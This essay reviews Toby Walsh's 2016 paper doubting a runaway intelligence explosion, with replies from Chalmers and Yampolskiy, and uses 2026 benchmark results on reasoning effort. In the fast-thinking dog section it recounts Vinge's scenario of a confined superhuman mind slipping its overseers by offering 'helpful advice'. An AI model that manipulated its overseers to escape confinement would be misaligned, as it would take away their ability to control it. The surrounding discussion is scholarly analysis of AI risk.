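# Toby Walsh's "The Singularity May Never Be Near": Six Arguments Against Runaway Machine Intelligence, and the Replies

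## The 2016 paper and the idea it attacks

The technological singularity is a hypothetical moment at which machines become able to raise their own intelligence, and then do so faster and faster until they far surpass humans. Writers have discussed it since the 1960s, mostly outside universities, some with hope and some with alarm. In February 2016 the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gave six reasons to doubt that it will happen. The paper is only a few pages long and contains no data or theorems. It is interesting because Walsh himself thought machines would overtake people within a few decades, and objected only to the idea that they would do so through runaway self-improvement.

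Walsh is a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, and in 2016 he also worked at Data61, an Australian research centre. His field is automated reasoning, especially constraint programming and satisfiability, in which a computer searches for values that meet a long list of conditions at once. The search can quickly become impractical as the list grows. Outside the field, people knew him for helping to launch a 2015 open letter against offensive autonomous weapons.

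Walsh presented the paper in Phoenix, Arizona, at a workshop on AI, ethics and society held alongside the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The tentative programme for 13 February, on the Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) page, gives the talk a blunter title, "Why the Technological Singularity May Never Happen". A week later Walsh posted the text on the preprint server arXiv. He co-edited the workshop's printed volume, but the contents list in dblp's *AAAI Workshop*, a computer science bibliography entry, does not include his own paper. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* came out again in AI Magazine in 2017, with a new abstract and the same six arguments in almost the same words. Walsh dropped one claim, that people use only a fraction of their brains' capabilities.

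### Where the idea came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved, often by going to infinity. Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. He recalled a conversation about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The conversation was about technology and human life in general, and the passage does not mention intelligent machines.

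In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought such a machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the century, and guessed that it would consist largely of artificial neural circuitry. The second prediction has held up much better than the first. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the mechanism back to a 1959 piece by Good, and cites Alan Turing's expectation in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers".

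Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected Ulam's term "singularity" with Good's ultraintelligent machine. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" to follow. He also described how he might be wrong. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, and the resulting machines, though very powerful, would never "wake up". Vinge also quoted in full Good's best-known sentence, which says that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to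 tell people how to control it. Walsh omits that condition.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near*, the book that Walsh's title answers. Kurzweil extrapolated from existing trends and put the singularity at around 2045. Vinge, in the notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), classed the book's scenario as a "soft takeoff", a transition that lasts years, as opposed to a "hard takeoff", which is over in a very short time.

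The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that human-level AI would quickly lead to greater-than-human AI, and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that this threatens humanity's existence. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book and found it markedly clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature. Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that full AI could end the human race by redesigning itself at an ever-increasing rate, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk gave similar warnings.

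Markoff (2016) reported in the New York Times that most researchers in the field still discounted an intelligence explosion. Walsh thought they had neglected a fair question, partly because the singularity had become mixed up with life extension and transhumanism. He did not find the idea wild, since intelligence might at some point follow the same kind of curve as computer hardware. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since 1975 (Moore's law), and the computations a machine can do per joule of energy had doubled about every 19 months since the 1950s.

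### Chalmers's argument, step by step

Good's reasoning takes up a few sentences, and it is hard to see where it could break. The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt it so that an opponent would have to name the step that fails. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses three labels. AI means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, means one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

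1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, and both timeframes are deliberately cautious. Every line also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops a system from using its ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go on.

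Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing to evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight, and to the prospect of simulating a brain in detail. For the second, he argues that people will probably reach AI by an *extendible* method, one that is easy to improve. He gives ordinary reproduction as an example of a method that isn't extendible, since better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. He thinks machine learning is extendible because people will probably be able to improve the learning algorithm soon after it has produced AI. Walsh quotes the sentence making this last claim to dispute it.

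The explosion comes from the third premise, which rests on what Chalmers calls the **proportionality thesis**, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. The thesis implies that this machine can design systems 10 percent more intelligent than any that people can design, so its best successor is 10 percent more intelligent than it is. The same holds for each successor, so after *n* generations intelligence has grown by a factor of 1.1ⁿ, which passes 100 at the 49th generation. The thesis has to hold only along one line of machines, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

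Chalmers himself listed the objections he would raise to the proportionality thesis. Intelligence might have an upper limit. Humans might not be at a point from which takeoff is possible. Gains might shrink, with a 10 percent improvement yielding 5 percent in the next generation and 2.5 percent in the one after. Or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Several of Walsh's objections appear on this list, which was published six years before his paper. Chalmers still found the thesis plausible, and thought it more likely that people or machines would choose not to continue than that the mechanism would fail. When he later answered 26 commentaries on his article, he called the thesis the key issue and regretted that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

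### What Walsh means by a singularity

Walsh's definition is narrower than most of its predecessors. He defines the singularity as the point at which people build a machine intelligent enough to redesign itself to be more intelligent, and its intelligence "starts to grow exponentially fast", soon passing human intelligence by orders of magnitude. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a later critique, sorts such claims by three components: a quantity, accelerated growth in that quantity, and a resulting break in human history. In Walsh's definition, the quantity is intelligence, the growth is exponential, and the result is a gap between machines and people rather than a break in history.

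A singularity, as Walsh defines it, requires a machine that redesigns itself, so there would be none if human engineers kept doubling the intelligence of machines by their own efforts. Exponential growth can be slow. A hundredfold gain takes between six and seven doublings, which is about 13 years if intelligence doubles every two years and about 130 if it doubles every twenty. The definition therefore relies on the word "quickly" to exclude the slow case.

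Walsh and Chalmers could therefore both be right. If machines reached AI++ through steady improvements over several decades, with people doing much of the work, Chalmers's conclusion would be true, but nothing Walsh would call a singularity would have happened.

Before the six arguments, Walsh raises two mathematical points, which he calls quibbles. One is that the technological singularity is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. Two functions of time, 1/(1−*t*) and 2ᵗ, both equal 1 at *t* = 0. The first grows hyperbolically, reaching 2 at *t* = 0.5, 10 at 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999, and it grows beyond any bound as *t* approaches 1. The second grows exponentially. It has only reached 2 at *t* = 1, and although it gets very large (1,024 at *t* = 10, roughly 10³⁰ at *t* = 100), it and its slope are finite at every moment. Every doubling of 2ᵗ takes the same time, whereas each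 doubling of 1/(1−*t*) takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into a finite period.

Walsh notes that many proponents argue only for the exponential kind, but Chalmers describes a case of the other. In it, each machine needs two years of its own subjective time to design a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent and runs twice as fast. The generations take two calendar years, then one, then six months, so the infinite series is over in four years. Chalmers agrees that the laws of physics would stop this at some point. The distinction makes little practical difference to anyone worried about the outcome, since a quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years without ever becoming infinite.

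Walsh's other, deeper quibble is that whether growth is exponential depends on the scale. A machine that scores 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in successive years is growing exponentially, but if we replace each score with its logarithm to base 2, the same machine scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, a linear gain of one point a year. Length and money have natural units that settle which description to use, but nobody has found a natural unit of intelligence. Chalmers also admitted that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails.

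Chalmers and Walsh deal with the problem in much the same way. Chalmers restricts himself to measures that agree well enough with intuition, and Walsh supposes that intelligence can be measured on some "appropriate and reasonable scale". Chalmers also offers a way to make the argument without talking about intelligence. It needs only some capacity that amplifies itself, such as skill at programming, and a link between that capacity and the ones people care about, such as doing science. Walsh doesn't take this up. His quibble that "intelligence will grow exponentially" has no definite meaning until someone fixes a scale also applies to the claim he goes on to defend, that intelligence will not grow exponentially.

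### What he grants, what he denies, and the six arguments

Walsh says explicitly that he is not predicting the failure of AI. He expected superhuman intelligence in "just 30 or 40 years", or roughly 2046 to 2056, and said that many of his colleagues did too. That is close to Kurzweil's 2045 and earlier than Chalmers expected, even though Chalmers defended the idea of a singularity. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised by even human-level AI within three decades, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

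Walsh denies that machine intelligence will run away. He suggests that we may have to program much of superhuman AI "painfully ourselves", and that its effects on the economy and society may be less dramatic than optimists or pessimists expect, though still large enough for work and war that planning should start now. It is harder to tell how firmly he rejects the singularity. In different places he writes that it might not be close, that it is improbable, and that we might never witness it. These are different claims, and he doesn't give a probability for any of them.

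He sets aside the general objections to machine intelligence that Turing had already considered, such as that machines cannot be conscious or creative, and keeps to reasons that bear on the runaway itself. There are six, under Walsh's own names:

- The "fast thinking dog": speed alone does not bring intelligence, and a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess.
- The "anthropocentric" argument: there is no reason to suppose that human intelligence is the tipping point past which runaway growth begins.
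- The "meta-intelligence" argument: the ability to do a task is different from the ability to improve one's ability to do it.
- "Diminishing returns": each improvement may add less than the last, or the problems to be solved may get harder faster than the machines get better.
- "Limits of intelligence": the laws of physics, or regularities that emerge in complex systems, may cap how intelligent anything can be.
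- "Computational complexity": even exponential gains in performance are no match for the hardest problems, and no gain at all will make an undecidable problem (one that no algorithm solves in every case) decidable.

### Yampolskiy's reply

The most direct answer came from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who spoke in the same session as Walsh in Phoenix. A year earlier, he had posted a long paper making nearly the same case as Walsh. It covered many of the obstacles to recursive self-improvement, the process in which a system gets better at making itself better. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) sets passages from that paper beside each of Walsh's six arguments, then criticises both. He thanks Walsh in the acknowledgements for encouraging and supporting the work.

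Yampolskiy finds the two sets of arguments almost identical, and calls this a successful replication that strengthens the conclusions they share. That seems generous, because both men had read Chalmers, who lists several of the same obstacles. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that the obstacles are real.

Yampolskiy concludes that the arguments "may not be as strong as initially appears". He accepts them as cautions, since gains might diminish, physical limits do exist, and undecidable problems will stay undecidable, but he denies that they make a runaway unlikely. Walsh thinks a singularity is possible but improbable, while Yampolskiy leans towards expecting one, though he accepts that it may not happen. He mostly answers Walsh by showing that an obstacle need not stop the process, for instance because a limit may be too far off to matter. Such answers can defeat a claim that the singularity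 is impossible, but they are weaker against Walsh's more usual claim that it is improbable, because a reader still has to judge how likely each obstacle is to stop the process.

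## Thought experiments: the fast-thinking dog and the human-level threshold

Walsh supports his first two arguments, the fast-thinking dog and the anthropocentric argument, with imagined cases rather than data. He borrowed the dog from Vinge, who had used it for a different purpose.

### Vinge's dog and Walsh's dog

The dog comes from a passage by Vinge about confining superhuman machines. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could use such machines safely if they confined them or bound them with rules. Vinge thought confinement would fail. He asked his readers to imagine being prisoners in a house, able to exchange only a little data with masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. At that ratio, ten years of a prisoner's thinking would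 take about five minutes of the masters' time.

Vinge called a human mind run at high speed weakly superhuman. Strong superhumanity would be something more, though he found it hard to say what. To show the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He added that the answer might change if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence dealt with the weak kind, while he thought the strong kind was a better guide to what was coming. He did not offer the dog as a reason to doubt the singularity, and he believed that even a weakly superhuman mind could talk its way out of confinement.

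Walsh uses the fast-thinking dog to answer the argument that silicon is faster than brain tissue and that its advantage doubles every two years or so under Moore's law. A dog with a faster brain, he writes, "is still unlikely to play chess". He grants that faster computers have helped AI learn more quickly and from more data, and that they will keep helping. But he says human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and he doubts that a faster clock speed can replace them.

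Walsh then appeals to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2008 that there was not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity. In most of the passage Walsh quotes, Pinker warns against treating a future as likely because one can picture it. His examples are domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars, which he heard about as a child and which never arrived. This is a fair warning about forecasts, but it has no bearing on whether faster thinking is better thinking. Pinker addresses that question only in his last sentence, where he says that processing power is not "pixie dust", which states Walsh's conclusion without giving a reason for it.

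In his 2018 book *2062*, extracted on Scroll.in, Walsh explains that the faster dog still can't talk, play chess or compose a sonnet partly because it "doesn't possess complex language". It will think about squirrels and sticks more quickly, but not much more deeply. This improves the argument because it attributes the dog's failure to the way its brain works rather than to a lack of time. Walsh also states his conclusion more carefully in the book, saying that processing speed alone *probably* won't lead to a singularity.

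### Speed and quality

Bostrom, whom Walsh treats as an opponent, makes much the same distinction between speed and intelligence, so the two agree about the dog. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2017) describes Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence thinks faster than humans. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together outperform any existing system. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom illustrates quality with animals that never reach human abilities, even when human instructors train them intensively.

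Yampolskiy disputes the claim that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He calls it speculation until someone tests it by speeding up an accurately simulated dog. Trainers have taught animals sign language and some basic maths, and longer training and new teaching methods have helped people with learning disabilities, whom others had considered a lost cause, learn very complex skills. He thinks a dog with thousands of years of training might well learn to play a decent game of chess, since its brain is a neural network very similar to a human one.

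Walsh anticipates the obvious objection that language and some other abilities depend on brain structures that dogs largely lack, so a dog would need millions of years of evolution rather than thousands of years of lessons. He responds by citing a 2007 *Lancet* report about a white-collar worker, as evidence that people missing most of their brain can have near-normal abilities, and a lecture on how the brain recovers after a stroke. This evidence is weak because these were all human brains, which had developed in the usual human way before or despite the damage. The cases show that a human brain can lose tissue and keep human abilities, but they are not evidence that a dog's brain could do something no dog's brain has ever done.

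Yampolskiy has a better example in the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that is too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if it ran faster. Speed alone makes the difference here, but only because people have already written the speech-recognition program. The slow chip would produce the same transcript with it, too late to be useful. Speed helps a system that has a working method but runs too slowly, and the dog has no method for chess. Similarly, Yampolskiy remarks that IQ tests are mostly timed, so a faster thinker would score higher. That is true of someone who understands the questions but runs out of time. Yampolskiy's own earlier paper supports Walsh on this point. In it, he argues that more memory and faster processors improve almost any system's performance but don't make it better at improving itself, which requires new algorithms.

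Research on human experts helps explain why the method matters so much. As Sotala summarises it, expertise consists mainly of good *mental representations*, which people use to judge what a situation means, which cues to watch and what to expect next. Novices reason carefully through the options but often choose badly because they don't know what is relevant. In one of Sotala's cases, a fire lieutenant's crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire when he felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed as soon as they had left. The fire was in a basement that he didn't know existed. He had noticed that the water had little effect and that the room was too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire. A novice with a hundred times as long to think would not have known how hot or loud the kitchen should be.

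Sotala concludes that AI systems can't reach intelligent conclusions by calculating every possibility either, and must learn models that pick out regularities in the world. This supports Walsh's premise but makes it less useful to him, because machine learning is designed to learn such models. Deep learning systems already find the important features of their data with much less human guidance than older methods needed. Speed also helps with the learning itself. People build representations through practice with feedback, and a fast machine can get a great deal of both in a field like chess, where it can play against itself and see who wins. It gains much less in a field like intelligence analysis, where an analyst may never find out whether a judgement was right.

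In *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey of research on the safety of human-level AI, Everitt, Lea and Hutter cite Sotala's article as an answer to Walsh's dog argument. They add the possibility of brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a human brain run on a computer. Neither point contradicts what Walsh says about dogs, but both are relevant because the machine that gets the extra speed need not resemble a dog.

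### Speeding up a researcher

The dog is a convenient choice for Walsh because it can't play chess at all, so thinking faster wouldn't help it. Extra speed would be more useful to a competent AI researcher. Everitt and colleagues report Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might think up to a million times faster than a human, which would give it well over a thousand years of mental work in a day. Vinge's prisoner is another example of a capable mind with extra speed.

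Walsh's singularity begins with a machine intelligent enough to redesign itself, so that machine can, by assumption, already do AI design. The dog is therefore a good argument against anyone who expects faster chips to produce intelligence by themselves, a view Vinge came close to when he dated the singularity largely by the trend in hardware. The argument has little force against someone who expects a machine that is already a capable researcher to get more done by running faster.

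But human minds also differ in quality. In *Genius dogs*, a message to an internet mailing list, Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if it were sped up enough, and whether a dog's brain would. In a reply, *Re: Genius dogs*, Hara Ra (1997) quotes Hal Finney's argument that an average person would never arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics, no matter how long or how hard they thought. If Finney was right, a thousand fast copies of an ordinary researcher would not match Einstein. They might still do a great deal of ordinary research, and his objection would not apply to a fast copy of an exceptional researcher.

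Some evidence suggests that patient work improves people's judgments even when they lack special knowledge. Sotala describes the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest in which the best participants, the "superforecasters", had no particular expertise in most of the questions. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing, they scored 0.25 at the end of the first year, against 0.37 for the other participants, and improved to 0.07 by the end of the second. One of them, Bill Flack, had to judge whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium. He first looked into whether polonium could survive in a body for years, then listed the ways it could have got there and investigated each. This takes a person time and effort, and Sotala suggests that an AI could investigate every possibility at once. The evidence that faster thinking would improve forecasts is indirect,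 since the superforecasters were an unusually able group and nobody tested the same people with more and less time.

A fast-thinking researcher would also have to wait for experiments to finish. Suppose someone spends half their working time thinking and the other half waiting. If their thinking became instantaneous, they would get only twice as much research done. Fast thinking would help more in AI than in most fields because AI experiments run on computers, but large ones still take time.

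### What happens when models think for longer

Current AI models allow a direct but modest test of the value of extra thinking. Many of them work through a problem in writing before they answer, and users can set how much effort they put into it. The length of this reasoning is measured in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A model that produces more tokens takes more steps before it answers, much as a faster brain fits more steps into an hour.

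In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets every variant in a group right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. The table gives this score for six of the models at low effort and at the highest effort tested.

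| Model | Average reasoning tokens, low → high effort | Maths and algorithms, % | Vision, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14 → 204 | 57.2 → 98.3 | 83.7 → 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 29 → 6,616 | 55.1 → 97.5 | 66.8 → 69.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 → 6,340 | 43.9 → 85.3 | 35.9 → 55.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 125 → 2,951 | 77.7 → 83.3 | 58.3 → 62.4 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 601 → 13,775 | 85.5 → 93.3 | 62.1 → 47.9 |
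| Gemini 4 Neon | 787 → 9,852 | 95.8 → 97.5 | 81.8 → 77.3 |

Longer reasoning usually helped a lot with maths and symbols and much less with pictures. Averaged over all 18 models, it added 28.5 percentage points on questions about following strict constraints and 26 on reordering or editing strings of text, but only 1.9 on counting objects. Visual perception errors made up 73 percent of all wrong answers. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained about 20 points on vision, and two Gemini models did no better overall despite using more than ten times as many tokens. The vision scores are also uncertain, often by more than ten points either way.

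A likely explanation is that the model can use further reasoning to correct a slip in a procedure it knows, but not to recover a detail it missed in the picture. That fits Walsh's view that thinking longer is no substitute for having the right abilities. Most of the improvement also came from the early reasoning. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a smaller model, scored 8 percent with no reasoning, 37 percent with about 1,000 tokens and 45 percent with about 3,500.

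However, the test's questions are elementary, which limits its bearing on the dog argument. At either level of effort, nearly every model could solve at least one variant in almost every group at least once, so the extra reasoning made models more consistent at things they could already sometimes do. Easy questions can't show whether it would also let them solve hard problems that had been out of reach, which a runaway would require. Kelly and colleagues also picked their questions because models had failed them, so the scores don't represent everyday use.

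### The human-level threshold

In his second argument, Walsh quotes a 2002 passage in which Bostrom says that human-level AI leads quickly to AI above the human level, that the period when machines and people are roughly matched "will likely be brief", and that people will soon afterwards be unable to compete. Walsh takes this as an example of the common assumption that human intelligence is a tipping point after which growth runs away.

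The quoted sentences are only a prediction that machines will pass through the human range quickly, which could happen without any tipping point if the range is narrow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cockroach scores 1 on an intelligence scale, a mouse 40, a typical adult 100 and the cleverest person alive 110, and that machines start at zero and gain two points every year. They need 50 years to match the typical adult and only five more to match the cleverest. The period of rough equality is brief even though growth never speeds up. Walsh himself describes human intelligence as one point on a wide spectrum that runs from cockroach through mouse to human, and then corrects "point" to a probability distribution.

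Walsh supports the argument with the history of science. Copernicus showed that the universe doesn't revolve around the Earth, Darwin showed that people differ little from apes, and Walsh expects AI to show that human intelligence is nothing special. By default, it is reasonable not to expect a threshold at the human level if nobody can say why one should lie there. But the same reasoning counts against expecting machines to stall at that level, so it gives some support to Bostrom's claim that they will soon move past it. Walsh also allows that some level of intelligence may be a tipping point, but he sees no reason to think it is the human level.

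### Which human?

Walsh next asks whether a machine has to surpass an average human or the smartest who ever lived. In *2062* he also considers the smartest person in the room, the smartest alive today and the smartest who might ever live, and says that no single, linear scale could measure human intelligence.

The question of *which* human sets the threshold makes a singularity harder to date, but is not by itself a reason to doubt that one will happen. A machine that keeps improving will pass the average person first and the smartest person later, and Chalmers has separate labels for the two stages. The point about scales is more serious, because a machine may be far above people at one skill and below them at another, in which case there is no moment when it reaches "the human level".

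Models in 2026 have uneven skills. Kelly and colleagues contrast AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, with failures on tasks that people find routine. They also ranked kinds of question by how accurately people and models answered them, and the two rankings were nearly opposite. People did best on vision and worst on maths and algorithms, while models did best on maths and worst on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. (The people worked without calculators, and the two groups answered somewhat different sets of questions, so only the order of difficulty is comparable.) Anyone who proposes a human-level threshold therefore has to say which skills it applies to.

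### The charge of circularity

Walsh acknowledges that some proponents have a reason for thinking human intelligence special. They argue that only humans can build things that amplify their own intellect, and that the intelligence humans build won't have to wait for reproduction and evolution. Walsh answers that this assumes its conclusion, because it takes for granted that people are intelligent enough to design an AI that is intelligent enough to start a singularity.

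The charge is fair against anyone who reasons only from human uniqueness. People have built calculators and chess programs, but it doesn't follow that they can build something that starts a runaway. Half of the charge is that people may not be able to build superhuman AI. Walsh can't press this half much, because he expects them to build it within 30 or 40 years, and Chalmers defends this step separately rather than simply assuming it. The other half, that a superhuman AI might still not be adequate to start a runaway, remains.

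In *2062* Walsh puts this more sharply, writing that there is "no logical reason" why a machine smarter than the people who built it must be able to build a smarter one still. He is right about the logic. Call the first such machine M. If M is better than people at designing machines, it can design anything they can. But M may be the best thing they can design, so it doesn't follow that M can design something better than itself. A successor is still likely, because the first version that works is seldom the best its makers could have managed. If the human designers could have gone on to improve M, then M can do so too. This is a reason to expect one further step, and perhaps several, but we can't infer from it how large the steps are or how long they continue.

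### Could the tipping point lie below us?

*2062* adds an argument that is not in the 2016 paper. Walsh thinks the tipping point, if there is one, is unlikely to lie below human intelligence. If it did, people could probably simulate a machine at that level today and use it to build a smarter one, which would begin the self-improvement, but nobody has done this. The tipping point could also be well above the human level, in which case people might not be smart enough to build a machine that reaches it.

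The argument has a gap, because simulating a machine requires knowing how it works, and being more intelligent than the machine doesn't guarantee that knowledge. People are more intelligent than mice, but that doesn't give them a design for a mouse's brain. A self-improving machine of less than human intelligence might be possible with a design that nobody has thought of yet.

The argument also assumes that intelligence comes in levels, so that a higher mind can do whatever a lower one can. Walsh rejected a single scale a few paragraphs earlier, and he was right to. A machine could be worse than people at most things but better at writing learning algorithms. Yampolskiy lists several other advantages that have little to do with a machine's level. Software can work without breaks, its owner can copy it, and it can edit its own source code quickly, which people can't do with their DNA. A person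 who imitated such a machine by hand would have none of these advantages and would be hopelessly slow. So the fact that people haven't set off a runaway is poor evidence that a machine somewhat below their level couldn't. Yampolskiy likewise wrote in an earlier paper that a self-improving system below the human level can't be ruled out, although he expected the minimum to be about human level.

That paper also gives a reason to think the threshold is higher. Human programmers have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence. Perhaps a mind has to be well above the human level before it can understand itself. The comparison is loose, because nobody designed the human genome to be understood, and nobody can rewrite an adult's brain, run it and see what changes. AI developers can test such changes to their systems every day,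 even if they understand those systems poorly.

Everitt and colleagues draw a related reply to Walsh from the work of the physicist Max Tegmark, who sorts life into three stages. Bacteria evolve both their hardware and their software. Humans evolve their hardware but design much of their software, for example by going to school. An AI could design both. On this view, the pace of improvement depends on how much of itself a system can redesign, and a system might gain that ability at any of several levels of intelligence.

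### The reply from the Church–Turing thesis

Yampolskiy's own reply draws on the theory of computation. A *Turing machine* is a simple imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. A *universal* Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given a description of that machine on its tape. The Church–Turing thesis states that a person working by a fixed method, with unlimited time and paper, can compute exactly those functions that some Turing machine can compute. Yampolskiy infers that human-level intelligence is equivalent to a universal Turing machine, which he calls "a very special machine". If so, some experts have a mathematical reason for treating the human level as special, and Walsh is wrong to attribute this treatment to vanity. Yampolskiy adds that people still debate whether the thesis can be proved.

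Universality is a real threshold, because a device that reaches it can do any job that a computer can do, given enough time and memory, instead of only certain jobs. But machines passed this threshold decades ago. The Intel 286 is universal apart from its limited memory, and it didn't set off an intelligence explosion, so reaching universality isn't enough to cause one.

The thesis also does not cover speed. Suppose a program takes 10¹⁵ steps to run. A computer that performs a billion steps a second finishes in under two weeks. A person who performs one step a second would compute the same function, but would need about 32 million years and so would not live to finish.

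Even if speed is not a constraint, someone has to supply the program. This is clearest in Bostrom's answer to his own 1997 question, where he describes how to make genius dogs. He would train each of twenty poodles to carry out the basic operations of a Turing machine, with coloured lights as input and a push of the paw as output. He would then copy their brains into an enormous computer and run them at high speed. Because bored dogs make mistakes, the majority answer counts, and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. If the instructions on the tape describe the brain of a human genius, the dogs will together perform feats of genius.

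Bostrom meant this partly as a joke, but it is a serious problem for Yampolskiy's reply. If the ability to carry out a Turing machine's steps made human intelligence special, it would make trained poodles special too. In the story, the genius is in the program, which none of the poodles understands. Two minds that could compute the same things, given unlimited time and the right instructions, can still differ greatly in what they can work out for themselves.

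### Replacing the researchers

A better reason to care about the human level is that people now do the work of improving AI. The supply of these people grows slowly, because each takes decades to raise and educate. Once a machine can do the work as well as they can, its owners can run as many copies as their computers allow, day and night. The argument doesn't assume that humans are special, only that they currently do this work. In the same way, a self-driving car can replace taxi drivers once it drives as well as they do.

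This also means that the machine has to match the people who currently do AI research, and only in the skills they use at work, rather than the average person or the cleverest who ever lived. It could still qualify if it failed at simple tasks outside that work, such as counting coffee mugs. Walsh can accept all of this, since he allowed for a tipping point somewhere and objected only to the lack of a reason for putting it at the human level.

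The reply also suggests why the change might feel sudden. Suppose machines do some share of the research almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. If the machines' share is half, research goes twice as fast. At 90 percent it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. The speed-up is 1/(1−*s*), where *s* is the machines' share, and it grows most steeply just before machines can do everything. The calculation is too simple, because it ignores the time experiments take and assumes the work stays the same as machines take it over. But it shows how replacing the last human tasks could matter more than replacing all the earlier ones. It also shows that if a single task made up a tenth of the work and only people could do it, research could go no faster than ten times its former speed.

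## The record of machine learning: doing a task versus improving the ability to do it

Walsh's meta-intelligence argument is that people who expect runaway machine intelligence confuse being good at a task with being good at improving how one learns tasks. A system could learn to understand texts or prove mathematical identities and still be no use for improving the algorithm it learned with. Walsh calls this one of the strongest arguments against a singularity, and Yampolskiy, who is more inclined to expect one, says it is "probably the strongest" of the six.

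Walsh supports this with the state of AI research in 2016 rather than an imagined case, so developments in the ten years since then can strengthen or weaken his argument.

### What Walsh observed

By 2016 deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had greatly improved speech recognition, computer vision and language processing. Walsh observes that none of this had improved deep learning itself. Researchers had devised every better algorithm themselves, and most of the recent gains had come from larger data sets and deeper networks. He quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, who said that earlier networks had set no records in recognising continuous speech because "they were not big enough". Walsh adds that learning algorithms often reach a ceiling on a task, after which no amount of tuning seems to help.

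In his 2018 book *2062*, Walsh uses the example of Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system from the Chinese company Baidu that learned to transcribe both English and Mandarin. Getting better at transcription doesn't make it better at designing learning algorithms. This is true but to be expected, because Deep Speech 2 only turns sound into text and so can't propose changes to its own algorithm. A fairer test needs a system that can read research papers and write programs, and no such system existed in 2018.

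Walsh also compares machines with people, who find it much easier to improve at one task than at learning in general. Test-makers regularly rescale IQ tests to keep the average score at 100. Without the rescaling, average scores would have risen over the past century by roughly three points a decade in many countries, a rise psychologists call the Flynn effect. Walsh considers this slow, and says that raising your IQ is about as slow and painful today as it was a century ago. He suggests that electronic brains may have the same trouble improving their ability to learn.

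Like Yampolskiy's comparison with human DNA, this one is weak, because an AI system is far easier to edit and test than a brain. During the century of slow IQ gains, people also became far better at solving problems together, through science, universities and eventually computers. Better tools and methods can speed up research without raising anyone's IQ.

### Chalmers's sentence and Yampolskiy's reply

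Walsh is responding to Chalmers's claim that if machine learning produces a human-level AI, then "soon after we will be able to improve the learning algorithm" and so reach AI+, a system more intelligent than any human. Walsh questions whether this is likely, because progress in learning algorithms has been neither especially rapid nor easy.

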